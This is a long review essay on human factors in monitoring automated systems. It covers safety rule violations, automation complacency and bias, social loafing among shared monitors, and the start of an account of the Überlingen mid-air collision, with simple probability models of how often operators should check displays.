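Mascini asked workers at a coke factory why they broke safety rules. Their reasons cast doubt on the usual assumption that the rules are good and people who break them are wrong. He thinks an inquiry after a disaster would have been unlikely to discover this, because people who know the outcome find it hard to judge the workers' conduct fairly.

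The disagreement is partly about the purpose of rules. *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys's 2013 review of research since 1986, contrasts two views of workplace safety rules. In the top-down view, experts write rules that limit what operators may do, and managers try to suppress violations. In the bottom-up view, rules come from skilled operators' experience, and much of those operators' competence is their ability to adapt rules to varied situations.

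On the top-down view, a contradiction in a manual is a defect that only the manual's author can repair. On the bottom-up view, operators will always meet conflicting rules and need the skill to resolve the conflicts. Dekker leans towards the bottom-up view. Hale and Borys try to learn from both. Their scheme for managing rules centres on checking how the rules work in practice and adapting them. Their approach seems sensible for monitoring, where an operator may need discretion over which instrument to check next but can't be expected to guess whose job it is to look.

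### How much a different reading could matter

A simple calculation shows how an operator's interpretation of one word could affect monitoring. Suppose a manual tells her to check a display "regularly", and she checks it every *T* seconds. A failure can begin at any moment, and she must notice it within *a* seconds.

If *T* is longer than *a*, she catches the failure in time only if it begins during the last *a* seconds before a check. Those seconds make up *a/T* of each interval, so that is her chance of catching it. If *T* is no longer than *a*, she always catches it.

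Suppose a failure is visible on the display for 10 seconds, and the manual tells operators to check "regularly". An operator who takes this to mean every 20 seconds has a 50 per cent chance of catching the failure, while one who takes it to mean every 60 seconds has a chance of about 17 per cent. Both could reasonably say they followed the manual. But the operator who checks more often has to look at the display 180 times an hour instead of 60, and she may have other duties.

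The formula assumes that she checks at exact intervals and recognises the failure whenever she looks. If she recognises it only 80 per cent of the time, her chances fall to 40 and 13 per cent. If she recognises it every time but checks at random moments with the same average spacing, her chance becomes 1 − *e*^(−*a/T*), or about 39 and 15 per cent. The gap between the two readings remains large in both cases.

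### The experiment that these studies did not run

The intervals of 20 and 60 seconds are invented. To find out how much wording changes monitoring, researchers could randomly give some operators consistent instructions and others contradictory or vague ones. Both groups would supervise the same automated system with the same failures. The researchers would record how often people looked at the relevant display, how many failures they missed and how long they took to notice the rest.

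Roth and colleagues come closest to this among the studies above, because they recorded how crews responded to a vague caution and to steps that did not fit. But they had no comparison group with a clearer caution, and they studied diagnosis and decisions rather than how often people checked a display. Lubold and colleagues recorded opinions and recollections. In research on industrial plants, Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, who studied safety rules in a Norwegian oil and gas organisation, still see a significant gap in researchers' understanding of how rules relate to working routines.

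The claim that inconsistent instructions make people monitor less well is therefore an inference from this evidence. It is plausible, since crews at two plants read the same phrase differently and many waited for a limit that the caution did not mention. Comparing airlines that have consistent manuals with airlines that have contradictory ones would be easier than running an experiment, but the results would be hard to interpret. An airline that writes careful manuals may also train its pilots more carefully, and the training could explain any difference in how well they monitor.

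## What causes automation complacency, and can instructions reduce it?

Automation complacency seems to arise mainly when people have other work to do while they watch a system that usually works well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Their participants, who were not pilots, did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a drifting marker on target and managed fuel by hand. They also watched a set of engine gauges handled by automation, and had to step in whenever it failed to deal with a malfunction.

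Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some participants, the automation's reliability was constant, and it dealt with either 14 of the 16 (87.5 per cent) or 9 (about 56 per cent). For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

Participants caught 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant. People who watched the gauges without automation caught over 70 per cent of malfunctions, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a review of research on attention and automation. Automation with constant reliability left people much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. Both automation groups had the same three tasks, so workload alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps the changes in reliability kept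 reminding people that the automation could fail.

In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to supervise. They caught the failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. This is the main evidence that complacency depends on competing work. That dependence may help explain why an earlier simulation of air traffic control found no such loss when a computer aid helped people look for conflicts between aircraft.

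The automation in these experiments failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than an airline would accept from an autopilot. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a pilot would miss a failure.

In later eye-tracking studies reviewed by Merritt and colleagues, operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated task. Two teams moved that task to the centre of the screen, but this did not help. Evidently, people can attend to something else even when a gauge is in front of them.

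### Attention, workload and experience

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, combined these findings in a model of how complacency develops. In their model, complacency begins with a person's readiness to rely on the automation, which depends on how reliable and consistent the system is, her attitude to technology, and how much other work she has. If she is busy and the system seems dependable, she shifts attention to her other tasks and checks fewer indications, or looks at them without taking them in.

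When an operator skips checks, usually nothing goes wrong. She gets her other work done and the checks seem unnecessary, so she may skip more of them. If she notices a failure, she starts to check more often again, but she is less likely to notice one when she seldom checks.

Parasuraman and Manzey think similar lapses of attention cause automation bias. An operator makes an omission error when she does nothing because no alarm sounded, and a commission error when she follows wrong advice.

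Complacency and bias can still do different amounts of harm. In a process control simulation, researchers let people get used to a diagnostic aid that was always right, then either removed it or made it give a wrong diagnosis. People who lost the aid knew they had to find the fault themselves, and they took longer and were somewhat less accurate. A wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest three ways a commission error can happen. The operator may check only some of the relevant information. She may check all of it and see that it contradicts the aid, but discount it. Or she may look at the contradictory reading without registering it. An instruction to check more instruments could help with the first but would do little about the other two.

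Gouraud and colleagues add that attention doesn't always move to another task. They describe a study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew approaches in a simulator and reported at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more under higher levels of automation when they weren't interacting with the system, and they tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead. Gouraud and colleagues see a link between mind wandering and complacency, but they do not claim to know whether a pilot's mind wanders because she trusts the autopilot or she becomes complacent because her mind has wandered.

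### Are some people more prone to complacency?

In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire to measure how prone a person is to complacency. According to Merritt and colleagues, four readers cut 100 statements about automation down to 16. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements such as that they felt safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Many later studies found that scores were related to task performance or error detection.

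Merritt and colleagues criticised this scale because it mostly measures trust in particular machines, some of them obsolete, such as video recorders. A person can trust cash machines and still monitor an autopilot carefully. Merritt's team therefore wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation under a heavy workload, and tested them on 475 people recruited online.

The answers fell into two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring. Only the monitoring statements were significantly related to how often people said they would check the automation in imagined situations. The correlation was 0.42 in size, so the statements accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in the answers about checking. People described both their attitudes and their imagined behaviour in the same survey, so the correlation may partly reflect a wish to be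 consistent. The new scale looks like an improvement, but an employer couldn't yet use it to identify people who will miss failures.

### How often should the operator have checked?

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were calling operators complacent without knowing how often they should have checked their displays. An operator with several displays has to leave each one unwatched part of the time, so she will sometimes miss a failure even if she divides her attention as well as possible. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they wrote, in a passage quoted by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance in *Complacency*.

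They would instead judge an operator against the optimal rate of checking, so someone who checks at that rate is not complacent even if she misses a failure.

This objection applies to the 1993 experiment. Participants detected 33 per cent of the failures, but whether they should have looked at the gauges more often depends on how much worse they would then have done on the other two tasks.

At work, the standard for adequate monitoring has to come largely from procedures, and contradictory procedures do not provide one. Suppose a manual requires the pilot monitoring to watch the flight path at all times, and also to finish a checklist before the aircraft reaches a certain height. While she spends 20 seconds on the checklist, the airspeed falls too low. An investigator could cite the first rule to conclude that she was complacent, or the second to conclude that she was doing her job. He will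 probably give the first rule more weight because he already knows that the airspeed was the problem.

Statistics on complacency can depend on many judgements about how much vigilance was adequate. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis by Mosier and colleagues of reports to NASA's confidential reporting system. Of the incidents in which the analysts suspected over-reliance on automation, 77 per cent involved what they judged to be a probable failure of vigilance.

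The standard also cannot be constant attention, which Mumaw and colleagues thought no pilot could sustain. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary without new data, extends their point to people in general. Under a rule that demanded such attention, every operator would count as complacent, and the word would no longer distinguish careful people from careless ones.

#### Using the cost of a missed failure

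Sometimes the cost of missing a failure can provide the standard that a manual lacks. As before, an operator who checks every *T* seconds has a chance of *a/T* of catching a failure that stays visible for *a* seconds, provided that *T* is at least *a*. Let failures occur at a rate of *λ* per second. Each missed failure costs *C*, and each check costs *k* because it interrupts other work. Her expected cost per second is

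*k/T* + *λC*(1 − *a/T*) = *λC* + (*k* − *λCa*)/*T*.

If *λCa* is greater than *k*, she lowers this cost by checking more often, until *T* equals *a*. Checking more often than that has no benefit, because she already catches every failure. If *λCa* is less than *k*, checking raises the cost, so she does best not to check at all.

Suppose a failure happens once an hour and stays visible for a minute. The operator has to make 60 checks to be sure of catching it, so checking every minute is worthwhile if missing the failure would be worse than making 60 checks. If the failure happens once in 100 hours, missing it has to be worse than making 6,000 checks. The best interval is one minute in both cases, if missing the failure is bad enough to justify the checks.

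Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they assigned penalties to the way people divided their attention in a multi-task flight simulation and found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which seems to suggest complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If growing confidence in the automation had made them complacent, it should have become less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. Perhaps the participants were still learning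 how to divide their attention among the tasks.

Their argument is a good reason not to treat every low detection rate as complacency, but it depends on the costs in the model and on how people time their checks. If the operator in the simpler calculation above checks at random moments instead of fixed intervals, her best rate is ln(*λCa/k*)/*a*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure that stays visible for a minute, this is about seven checks a minute when *λCa* is 1,000 times *k*. If failures become ten times rarer, it falls to between four and five. In this case, more reliable automation does justify fewer checks, but not proportionally fewer.

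When a system is very reliable, it is hard to weigh the harm of a missed failure against the effort of checking. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use. If such a failure were visible for a minute, checking every minute would be worthwhile only if missing the failure were more than 600 million times as bad as making one check. A crash might well be that bad, but an operator can't be expected to work this out during a flight. She also needs to know how much her other duties matter, which determines *k*, and she can't learn this from instructions that conflict about priorities.

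### Information, training and accountability

Some instructions seem to help people notice failures. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson told participants how the automation's reliability depended on the context. In conditions that had previously produced poor detection, these participants detected significantly more failures than participants in earlier experiments who had received no information about reliability.

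This result is encouraging because information is easy to provide. Unlike an order to stay alert, it tells people when a check is most likely to find something. But the comparison was between separate experiments, so the participants may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would randomly assign people in a single experiment to receive the information or not.

People may respond more to failures they have experienced than to warnings. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in a process control simulation with 24 participants and an aid that diagnosed faults. They measured complacency by how much of the relevant information participants looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Participants generally checked too little information, but those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training were significantly less complacent. Commission errors were associated with high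 complacency, although some participants checked too little and still avoided them.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, ran a similar experiment, also with 24 participants, but their aid had an alarm as well as a diagnostic function. During training, some participants experienced malfunctions that triggered no alarm. The others were only told that failures might occur, which is much like reading a warning in a manual.

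Other researchers tried teaching people about automation bias or holding them accountable. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt gave some participants training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes (*Automation Bias and Errors*, 2000). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made participants accountable for their performance in a simulated flight task (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000). Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had earlier tested accountability with professional pilots (*Automation Bias*, 1998).

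| What the researchers changed | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Participants experienced missed alarms in training, instead of only hearing that failures might occur | Fewer | No effect found |
| Participants learned about automation bias | No reduction | Fewer |
| Participants were accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions | Fewer | Fewer |
| Professional pilots were accountable for their performance | No significant effect | No significant effect |

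Participants who experienced missed alarms became wary of the alarm, but not of the diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues found that complacency towards the diagnostic function did not change either. If this result holds up, an instructor who wants people to question wrong diagnoses has to show them wrong diagnoses, not just missed alarms.

The experiment was small, however. With two groups of 12, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. It could easily have missed a moderate reduction in commission errors.

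The pilots' results are a reason for caution about accountability, because the experimenters' demands for it had no significant effect on them. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors, but that is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Professionals may also feel accountable for a flight already, so that telling them so in an experiment adds little.

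Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the research up to 2010 that practice alone does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The second claim is easier to defend if "prevent" means "eliminate". The experiments suggest that some kinds of training and accountability reduce some errors, but none eliminated them.

In these experiments, information about when automation is unreliable seemed to change what people noticed, which suggests why the content of a manual might matter. None of the experiments included contradictory instructions, so we can only guess whether a contradiction would undo that benefit.

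### Railway signallers at work

Most of this evidence comes from people who learned an unfamiliar task in a laboratory, but Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched experienced railway signallers at four British control centres. The signallers supervised Automatic Route Setting, which sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late train should go first. The system does not show in advance which route it will set. A signaller who expects a poor choice can set the route manually first or switch off the automation for one section of track.

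Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers, three of them twice, for 90 minutes at a time. Every five seconds, an observer recorded what the signaller was doing. "Quiet time" meant anything unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper, chatting or making tea.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest and highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4–66% |
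| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

The signallers differed widely even when they worked at the same desk, at the same time of day and with nearly the same trains. Balfe and colleagues attribute most of this variation to differences between individuals. But a person's habits evidently don't explain all of it, because one signaller they observed twice at the same desk behaved very differently the second time, although everything was reportedly running smoothly on both occasions.

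After each observation, the signallers rated 19 statements about the automation. Balfe and colleagues then compared the signallers who had intervened least with those who had intervened most, relative to others at the same desk. Those who had intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also trusted it more and found it more predictable. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated its competence, whereas laboratory studies had usually found that reliability and competence mattered most.

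Signallers who understand the automation may intervene less because they can predict what it will do next. The study can't establish this, because it relied on signallers' ratings of their own understanding and didn't test it. Those who intervened less were more likely to agree that the system gives explicit information on its intended actions, although it doesn't indicate the route it will set. Some of them may have been expressing a generally favourable view of the system rather than knowledge of how it works.

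The statistics also need to be read with caution, because the comparison involved only eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. With 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, about three significant differences would be expected by chance alone. Balfe and colleagues found nine among the individual statements, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, though any single difference might be.

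Signallers who monitored a lot did not differ significantly in trust or understanding from those who monitored little, which is the result most relevant to complacency. However, signallers with more quiet time found the system easier to understand and had more confidence in its decisions when they were unsure of them. Balfe and colleagues think this may have implications for complacency, especially in automated driving.

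But the study did not measure missed failures and had no standard for how often a signaller should look at the screens. A signaller who read the newspaper for two minutes may have known that no train would need a decision for five. None of them stayed away from his desk for as long as three minutes. Posture is also a poor guide to attention. Observers recorded signallers as monitoring passively when they sat back in their chairs, and this took up 27 per cent of their time, against 21 per cent for active monitoring. Yet signallers often intervened straight after sitting back, so they must have been following at least some of what was on the screens.

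### Which findings have other researchers repeated?

The best-supported finding is that people miss failures of automation that usually works well. Merritt and colleagues cite several experiments in which complacency increased with the automation's reliability. In another experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they worked without it.

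In a more recent study of automation that rarely fails, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, and only 34 per cent of participants correctly identified the target that it missed. Parasuraman and colleagues had found in 1993 that people who did nothing but monitor caught failures very efficiently. The newer result suggests that people may miss rare failures even when they have little else to do.

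More than one study has also found an effect of experiencing failures, though most of this work comes from one group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. They found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of correct advice did. Manzey and colleagues found the same in 2012. The evidence on accountability is less consistent. Accountability helped in one experiment but had no significant effect on pilots in another.

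*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examines what happens when operators use one automated aid to check another. In a simulated air traffic control task, participants had one aid that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict and a more advanced aid that automated more of the task. Reliable highlighting could help them notice when the more advanced aid failed. When the highlighting failed as well, they detected fewer of the advanced aid's failures, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to show them where to look.

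If a manual tells an operator to compare an automated recommendation with a highlighted display, and both depend on the same faulty sensor, she can follow the instruction exactly and still miss the failure. An instruction to cross-check should name a source that is unlikely to fail at the same time.

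## What happens when it is unclear who should be watching?

Two people who watch the same system can both fail if each leaves the checking to the other. In several laboratory experiments, people who shared a monitoring task checked less than people who did it alone, and pairs did little better than single operators. But those participants knew they shared the duty. Research on people who are unsure of their duties is older and comes mostly from ordinary jobs, where this uncertainty is weakly linked to performance.

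### Role ambiguity in ordinary jobs

*Organizational Stress* (1964), by Robert Kahn and colleagues, brought role ambiguity and role conflict into the study of work. It treated a job as a set of expectations that managers, coworkers and others have of the person doing it. According to *Role Stress*, QIC-WD's summary of later research, people who report role ambiguity also tend to report role conflict.

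In 1970 Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published a questionnaire that became the usual way to measure role ambiguity and role conflict. Respondents rate how true statements are of their jobs, for example that they know what their responsibilities are or that they receive incompatible requests from different people.

Tracy and Johnson criticized the wording of these statements in 1981, as did House himself, with Schuler and Levanoni, in 1983. Because the ambiguity statements describe a clear job and the conflict statements describe a difficult one, someone who tends to agree with whatever she reads will score low on ambiguity and high on conflict, regardless of what her job is like. The ambiguity statements are also mostly about what the respondent knows, while the conflict statements are largely about what other people demand. The two scores may differ partly for these reasons.

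Jackson and Schuler combined the results of many such studies in 1985. Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, repeated the analysis with about twice as many samples, 74 for ambiguity and 54 for conflict. They estimated that job performance has a correlation of −0.21 with role ambiguity and −0.07 with role conflict. If ambiguity and performance are both normally distributed, a correlation of −0.21 means that about 43 per cent of people with above-average ambiguity perform better than average, compared with 57 per cent of everyone else. The difference for role conflict is very small, at 48 per cent compared with 52 per cent.

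In *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance*, Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues (2008) combined 169 samples totalling 35,265 employees. They found that ambiguity, conflict and five other sources of stress each correlated negatively with performance on average.

These correlations don't show that unclear duties make people work worse. A manager may explain less to an employee she thinks is weak, or an employee who is struggling may describe his job as unclear. *A Path Analytic Study of the Consequences of Role Conflict* mentions only three analyses up to 1977 that used correlations to look for causes.

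The questionnaire is even weaker evidence about monitoring, because it measures whether people feel uncertain. If two pilots are each sure that the other is watching the altitude, neither feels any ambiguity, so both would get a good score while nobody watches it. A general rating of someone's work is also a poor guide to whether she looked at the airspeed in a particular ten seconds. Asking her may not help either. In a study of accountability by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

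### When does a second monitor help?

Suppose two people each have a chance *p* of catching a failure, and whether one catches it is independent of whether the other does. They both miss it with probability (1 − *p*)², so the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − *p*)².

If two people each have an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a failure, the pair has a 75 per cent chance of catching it. But if sharing the job cuts each person's chance to 25 per cent, the pair catches only 44 per cent of failures, which is worse than one person at 50 per cent. The pair does better than that one person only if each member's chance stays above about 29 per cent.

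In general, two people match one person whose chance is *p* if each of them has a chance of 1 − √(1 − *p*).

| Chance for one person alone | Chance each of two people needs to match it | Proportion of the solo chance that each must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 59% |
| 78% | 53% | 68% |
| 90% | 68% | 76% |
| 99% | 90% | 91% |

The more reliable people are when monitoring alone, the smaller the drop in reliability that cancels the benefit of adding a second monitor. If two people would each catch 99 per cent of failures alone, the second is no help once working together lowers each person's rate to about 90 per cent. The same calculation applies when a company reduces two monitors to one, as Uber did in its automated test cars.

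The number of failures two operators catch depends on how their checks are timed relative to each other, as well as on how often each one checks. The operator in the earlier example, who checks every 20 seconds, catches half of the failures that stay visible for 10 seconds. Two such operators catch 75 per cent of these failures if the timing of their checks is unrelated. If they always check at the same moment, the second operator adds nothing and they catch only 50 per cent. If they take turns at even intervals, one of them checks every 10 seconds and they catch every failure. A procedure that staggers their checks could therefore catch more failures than letting each operator check independently.

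Adding more people can eventually make monitoring less reliable. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a calculation by Scott Sagan, who was writing about guards at nuclear facilities. He assumed that each person added to a crew makes the individuals about 15 per cent less reliable. Crews of two or three then do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. For example, if one guard is 90 per cent reliable and each extra guard lowers everyone's reliability by 15 percentage points, two or three guards together reach about 94 per cent, four reach 91 and five only 83.

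### Sharing the monitoring in a simulated control room

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Cymek and colleagues looked for it in a simulated chemical plant with 36 participants, all but one of them students. Each participant used mental arithmetic to order chemicals, worked a set of valves to exchange coolant, and monitored automation that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, participants had to open two readings.

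Some participants did all three tasks alone. The others shared the monitoring with a partner on the other side of a partition and were told that only the team's result would count. The automation made 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes.

| | Diagnoses fully checked | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Each partner in a pair | 85 | 59% |
| At least one partner in a pair | 125 | 87% |
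| A pair, if neither partner had checked less than a person alone (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

People who shared the task in pairs each checked significantly less than people who worked alone. Together, a pair checked somewhat more than a single person, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were probably only about nine pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

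The pairs did slightly better than the 83 per cent that the formula gives for two independent people at 59 per cent each, so partners don't seem to have skipped the same checks. They lost most of the expected benefit because each partner checked less. Their advantage was largest in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone gradually checked a little more, while people with a partner gradually checked a little less. The automation never made a mistake in this experiment, so the figures measure how often people checked, not how many failures they would have missed.

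Domeinski, Wagner, Schöbel and Manzey found in 2007 that people checked automation less if they believed a partner was checking it too. Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel found the same in 2013. Participants who believed they had a partner were also more likely to overlook a failure. Neither team compared a pair's combined performance with one person's, and people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have done better.

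Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured missed failures in two further experiments with similar tasks. People who shared the monitoring found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than individuals. Participants who shared the task but expected feedback afterwards on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals.

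It is a little surprising that pairs had no advantage without feedback. If each partner finds 25 per cent fewer failures than a person working alone, and their misses are independent, the pair should still do better than that person, unless the person finds more than about 89 per cent of failures. People working alone may have been that good, or partners may have tended to miss the same failures. The experiments may also have been too small to show a modest benefit.

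### Crews and individuals in a simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt also compared crews with individuals in their experiment on training against automation bias, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. They flew a simple simulation with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions, but the other instruments were always right, and participants knew this.

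In the two-person crews, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for other cockpit duties. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure.

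This is fairly strong evidence that a second person does not reliably prevent automation bias, but it doesn't show why. Skitka did not record how often each crew member looked at the instruments. A co-pilot may have looked less because he had a partner, or because he was busy multiplying. Or he may have noticed a problem but failed to get the pilot to act. A companion study at NASA used professional pilots but had no solo pilots for comparison, so it could show that crews make these errors but not whether they make fewer than individuals do.

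### Checking another person's results

Often the second person checks the first person's work afterwards instead of watching alongside. The checker can then see how good the first person is, which seems to affect how carefully she checks. In an experiment Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When participants who went second saw that the first person made almost no errors, they checked less and less often. They missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

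*Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes a 1997 study in which Conte and Jacobs asked students to find 12 errors in transcripts. The students made more mistakes when they thought they were working with a highly reliable partner than when they worked alone or with a less reliable one.

Bertović did not find such an effect in two experiments. Most of her participants were trainees in non-destructive testing, the practice of looking for flaws in a part without damaging it. Participants searched for signs of possible defects in ultrasound images of a copper canister made to hold spent nuclear fuel. The images contained 37 such signs.

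In one experiment, 29 people did the task twice. One time they believed they were working alone, and the other time they believed a partner would go over the same images later. Their performance did not differ significantly. In both conditions, they missed one critical sign and measured five or six incorrectly on average. Because they did the task twice in one session, people may have repeated what they did the first time, which could have hidden a difference.

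In the other experiment, 55 people checked a report, supposedly by a previous inspector, that contained 13 errors. Telling some participants that the inspector had long experience had no significant effect, perhaps because they could see how many mistakes he had made. Participants ended up with fewer missed defects and false alarms than the inspector had. Bertović suggests that they may have worked harder to make up for a poor colleague. The experiment can't establish this, since even a fairly careless checker would remove some of the errors from a bad report.

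The participants were mostly classmates or colleagues who found the task interesting and relevant to their careers, and they knew it concerned nuclear waste. Bertović thinks this may have kept them from loafing. If so, experiments with students who have no stake in the task could exaggerate how much professionals loaf.

### Sharing the work with a machine

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked in *Lean back or lean in?* whether people also loaf when their partner is a robot. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis had found no sign of loafing in people's performance. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls, and they packed as many bags and made as few mistakes with a partner as they did alone.

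In the 2023 experiment, 42 students searched for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and the students had to move a small window over them to see any part clearly, which let the researchers record where they looked. Half the students worked alone. The others received images on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter the robot missed five defects.

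People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each image, searched for about the same length of time and said they felt responsible for the task. Those who worked with the robot may have looked at the defects without noticing them.

The statistical evidence is borderline. The published *p*-value is 0.029, but the reported *z* of −1.83 gives about 0.07 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test gives 0.03, and the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference.

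It is also unclear whether this was social loafing. Only people in the robot group saw red marks on the boards, and the marks may have drawn their attention away from unmarked defects. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group that saw the same marks but heard nothing about a teammate.

Skitka had found a larger effect with an automated aid that was not presented as a colleague. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. They reported this after the task, so their answers may partly describe what they had done rather than explain it.

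Even if people did relax because of the robot, the combination worked well. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a person who kept its correct marks and found 3.3 of the remaining five would finish with about 94. A person working alone found about 77, or 80 per cent. A second monitor can be worth having even if the first becomes less careful, provided that the second is good and tends to miss different things.

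### Effort, trust and misunderstanding

A person who checks less when she has a partner may be making less effort, trusting the partner to catch problems, or misunderstanding whose job it is to check. These explanations overlap, since trust can be a reason to make less effort, but they call for different remedies.

Misunderstanding is the easiest cause to fix with a clearer procedure. A rule assigning one pilot to watch the altitude while the other programs the flight computer would prevent it, if both know the rule. However, misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the results from the simulated chemical plant. Cymek and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that they were solely responsible for the monitoring. The median was 4 among those working alone and 1.5 among those with a partner. The participants with partners evidently understood that they shared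 the duty, and they still checked less. None of these experiments gave people a vague or contradictory division of duties, so the harm from misunderstanding remains unmeasured.

The best evidence for reduced effort is that people checked more when they expected individual feedback, even though they still had a partner. This fits Karau and Williams's theory that people work hard on a shared task to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect a result they value. Clearly stating that both people are responsible for monitoring does not solve this problem. A procedure would have to make each person's checks visible, for instance by recording them separately. It is uncertain whether this would work as well on professionals, since imposed accountability had no significant effect on the pilots Mosier and colleagues tested.

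Trust depends on what people know about their partner. In research for Marold's 2011 thesis, participants who were told that their partner was motivated to do well checked less than people working alone, while those told that the partner might be loafing put in more effort. Writing a manual to reduce people's trust in a good colleague would make little sense, and ordering them to check may not work either. In Skitka's experiment, some participants were told to verify every instruction from the automated aid, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced their errors. Those participants were checking a machine, but an order to double-check a colleague could easily fail in the same way.

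A procedure can instead keep the second person from seeing the first person's answer. German nuclear safety standards require the plant's owner and an authorised inspector to carry out certain manual ultrasonic tests independently, and they compare results only afterwards. Even so, Bertović notes, the two inspectors often know each other and have probably seen the results of earlier inspections. Practitioners in other industries, such as chemicals, told her that a second person rarely inspects the same area. Usually a supervisor just checks the report sheet, which would not show a crack the inspector missed.

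## What happened at Überlingen and Three Mile Island?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154M airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller had instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend. Before they answered, an automatic system in their cockpit commanded them to climb. They kept descending, and so did the Boeing's crew, whose own system had commanded a descent.

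*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), lists contradictory regulations and manuals among the causes of the Überlingen accident. It also found that the controller was working alone at night, without the alert that should have warned him. The accident is therefore a good case for asking how much conflicting written procedures contribute when other things also go wrong.

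### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses radio signals from other aircraft to work out whether a collision is likely. It first gives a traffic advisory, which alerts the pilots. If the danger persists, it gives a resolution advisory, a command to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend.

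Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, gives the basic formula for the timing. If *R* is the distance between the aircraft, the time left is

*τ* = *R* / (−*dR/dt*).

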